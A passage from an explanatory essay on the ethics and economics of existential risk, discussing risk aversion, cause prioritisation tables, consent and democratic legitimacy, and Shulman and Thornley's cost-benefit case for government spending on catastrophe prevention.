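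The argument may go wrong in its numbers. If the long happy future were about three times as good, preventing extinction would again be better at this level of risk aversion. The happy future's very low probability matters even more. If both long futures were 10,000 times as likely, the happy one would have a 10% chance and the miserable one a 0.1% chance. The ratio between their probabilities would be the same, but their weights would be about 3.2% and 0.15%, and preventing extinction would be clearly better. Pettigrew shows that his result holds for a wide range of extinction probabilities, but it doesn't hold for every plausible view of what happens if humanity survives.

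Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, also object to the hiking argument. They suspect that readers want the leader to turn back because it seems wrong to expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This would also explain why it seems acceptable for a doctor to perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. They don't claim that there is a duty to avoid imposing such risks, only that it would fit common intuitions more naturally than Pettigrew's principle does. Using future people's attitudes to risk is also problematic because present choices affect which people will exist and how cautious they will be. In one of their examples, parents will have a cautious child if they move to the suburbs and a bold one if they move to the city. Either child would face the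 same gamble between a happy and an unhappy life, but the bold child would value that gamble more. If the parents judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, they should move to the city even if life there would be slightly worse.

In their strongest reply, they accept risk aversion but argue that people worried mainly about a miserable future can work directly on what might cause it, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of misery with a chance of a good or mediocre future than with a chance of extinction. Trying to cause extinction could also backfire, because few people would agree to it and imposing it violently could make a miserable future more likely. Pettigrew's argument is therefore a better reason to improve the future than to cause extinction.

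Risk aversion has the opposite effect if extinction is the worst outcome someone takes seriously. In the worked example, an existential catastrophe had a 0.08% chance of happening. With R(x) = x^1.5, its weight rises to about 0.12%, which makes preventing it about 50% more valuable.

### Risk attitudes and the choice between causes

People can also be averse to wasting their money or making things worse. Rethink Priorities examined this in 2023 by comparing existential risk projects with malaria nets and campaigns for farm animals. It counted only people alive over the next 120 to 180 years, which left out nearly all of the bonus. It described twelve hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk, which differed in how likely they were to have any effect, how likely that effect was to be good, and how large it was.

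The table shows some of the results for someone who simply maximizes expected value. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the benefits are in healthy years of human life or their equivalent:

| Use of the money | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected risk reduction per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 basis points | 13 |
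| Existential risk, scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 basis points | 88 |
| Existential risk, scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 basis points | 188 |
| Existential risk, scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 basis points | 844 |
| Malaria nets | – | – | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, low moral weight | – | – | – | 73 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, higher moral weight | – | – | – | 1,132 |

The choice between existential risk and animal welfare depends heavily on how much hens matter. Most of these existential risk projects do well compared with malaria nets, even without a large bonus. Rethink Priorities regards two causes as competitive if they are within a factor of ten of each other, which is sensible when the numbers are this uncertain. By that standard, scenarios 1 and 3 are competitive with malaria nets, while scenario 4 is about ten times as good.

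Scenarios 3 and 4 would reduce existential risk by the same amount if they succeeded, but if scenario 3 has any effect, there is a 45% chance that it increases the risk. A donor who is even slightly averse to doing harm or achieving nothing should consider scenario 3 worse than not spending the money. Scenario 4 is still better than not spending the money for a donor who is slightly or moderately averse. But even slight risk aversion brings the value of most of the plausible projects with good odds to within a factor of ten of that of malaria nets.

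These results apply to donors who care whether their own money prevents a catastrophe. A donor could instead value lowering the probability of a catastrophe, even if none would have happened anyway. Such a donor might still be averse to ambiguity, preferring known probabilities to unknown ones. Rethink Priorities found that projects very likely to lower the risk keep most of their value for this donor, and some remain more than ten times as good as malaria nets.

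Caring about one's own impact is a doubtful reason to choose a cause. Suppose a hundred donors each consider a different project with a 5% chance of preventing the same disaster. Each might prefer something safer to avoid wasting their money, but if all the projects go ahead and their results are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds. The people whom the disaster would have killed have no reason to care which donor succeeded. A more serious concern is that some projects could make a catastrophe more likely, endangering people who never chose to take part.

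### Contested values, connected threats and consent

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the dominant approach to existential risk builds in contested values, tends to treat threats one by one, and gives little say to the people its conclusions would affect.

Some of the contested values are built into the definition of existential catastrophe. If humanity stopped developing new technology but lived comfortably until the Earth became uninhabitable, Bostrom would call this an existential catastrophe. The formula could give this outcome nearly the whole bonus even though nobody had died early. Someone who never hoped for space settlement or much more advanced minds might not see it as a catastrophe at all.

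Analysts can partly fix this problem by reporting expected deaths, the probability of extinction and the loss of other possible futures separately, then showing how the ranking changes with the bonus B. They still can't determine by calculation which value of B is right.

Treating threats one by one is easier to correct, at least in principle. In an earlier example, allowing for pandemics that follow nuclear wars raised the expected badness of nuclear war by about half. But the estimates needed are hard to make. Five risks form 20 ordered pairs, and each pair needs an estimate of how often the first risk leads to the second and how likely the combination is to be existential. Forecasters already disagree greatly about single risks. A formula built around events can also miss gradual changes that weaken defences, unless someone includes their effect on each catastrophe.

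Ranking risks by expected badness also ignores whether the people at risk have consented, and more accurate estimates can't fix that. Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone. With no extra weight for extinction, that is 800 expected deaths. If the experiment would lead to a treatment that saves 1,000 people, it should go ahead on expected deaths alone. Billions of people who had never heard of it could still reasonably complain that a few scientists had no right to take that chance with their lives.

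Defenders of expected badness can reply that refusing to calculate doesn't remove value judgments. A government that spends ten times as much on one threat as on another has already judged their importance, and a formula at least lets critics see the numbers and replace them. Asking the public isn't straightforward either. Future people can't take part, and Coleman and colleagues found that a single preliminary question can greatly change people's answers about extinction.

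This reply is convincing as a defence of calculation but doesn't answer the complaint about who decides. Unstable opinions are a reason to give people time and information before asking them. An elected body could, for instance, set a maximum acceptable risk for experiments, and analysts could then compare only the options below it.

### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments can't act on the full bonus. If a government were willing to pay $7 million to prevent one death-equivalent, a bonus of 10^16 would justify spending $70 trillion to lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. That is more than twice what the United States produces in a year. A government committed to this view might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or pay scientists high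 salaries not to work on technologies with even a very small risk, and voters would soon remove it.

Shulman and Thornley think this sacrifice is unnecessary, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more than they do now. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than the tournament's 10% of humanity. For the next hundred years, they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 90% × 97% × 95%, or about 83%, leaving a 17% chance of catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a population of up to 9 billion, so an average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten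 years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Their itemized estimate is about $320 billion:

- $176 billion for vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefence, based on a budget request by the Biden administration.
- $122 billion for a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and waterways.
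- Up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk and another $10 billion for AI safety and governance.
- Just under $1 billion for the body that supports the Biological Weapons Convention.

To put a price on the benefits, they use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, with a main figure of $11.8 million. Shulman and Thornley calculate the benefits with deliberately unfavourable assumptions and then with ones they consider more reasonable:

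| | Unfavourable | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

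On the unfavourable assumptions, each American pays about $1,200 over the decade and becomes about 1 in 1,800 less likely to die in a catastrophe. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the measures would be worth the money even if future generations didn't matter. The calculation leaves out everyone in other countries and catastrophes that kill fewer than 5 billion people.

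The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley don't derive the 0.1 percentage points from evidence about each measure. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that match what we know about ours, and they judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. If the risk is 1.85% per decade, the measures would have to remove about a twentieth of it, which seems achievable. But the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave only a 1% chance that, by 2100, more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period, or about 0.13% per decade. The measures would then have to remove about three-quarters of the risk to achieve the same reduction. Even with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, they would have to remove about a fifth of it to be worth $400 billion. The case for the programme therefore depends on disputed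 forecasts.

Some of the case for reducing catastrophic risk has stronger evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the annual chance is around 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures they list would cost. A government could accept this argument without holding any view about extinction.

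People reveal the value of a statistical life through choices such as accepting slightly more dangerous jobs or buying smoke alarms, so it may not apply to a catastrophe that kills most of the world at once. People might pay more to avoid such a catastrophe because they would also lose their families and their society, or less because nobody can buy protection without everyone else's help. A government that counts only its own citizens will also spend too little from a global point of view. At $7 million per life, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $1.27 trillion to the United States before discounting, but only about $19 billion to a country of 5 million people. Shulman and Thornley recommend that countries share the costs, which would make more measures worthwhile for each of them.

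### What is lost without the bonus

Leaving out B changes which measures look best. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance this century that a shelter for 10,000 people would save humanity from extinction. If we count only its occupants, the shelter saves one expected life, worth $7 million at the lower figure. If the bonus B is 100 billion, it also prevents 10 million expected death-equivalents. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would almost never justify such a shelter, even if it were among the best ways to protect humanity's future.

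It would also favour work on nuclear war, which on Ord's figures would have a 1 in 50 chance of being existential if it happened. With a large bonus, a government would move some of that money to AI and engineered pandemics, and would pay for measures against them that cost more than the lives they save now would justify.

Shulman and Thornley think the loss would be small, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports the most effective measures and each further measure has less risk left to remove. This is plausible, but people who accept a very large bonus might not consider the loss small. If B is 100 trillion, protection that leaves just a hundredth of a percentage point more extinction risk is worse by the equivalent of 10 billion deaths, which is more than the number of people alive today.

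Shulman and Thornley would have the government count only as much of the bonus as voters are willing to pay for. Cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay for moral reasons, and the US Department of Justice has considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters and similar projects. People who want it to spend more would have to persuade their fellow citizens. Shulman and Thornley think they should also promise not to lobby for more than those citizens support, because the public might otherwise suspect them of wanting to impose the full bonus and reject even the measures that benefit everyone. Private donors could still use whatever bonus they believe in.
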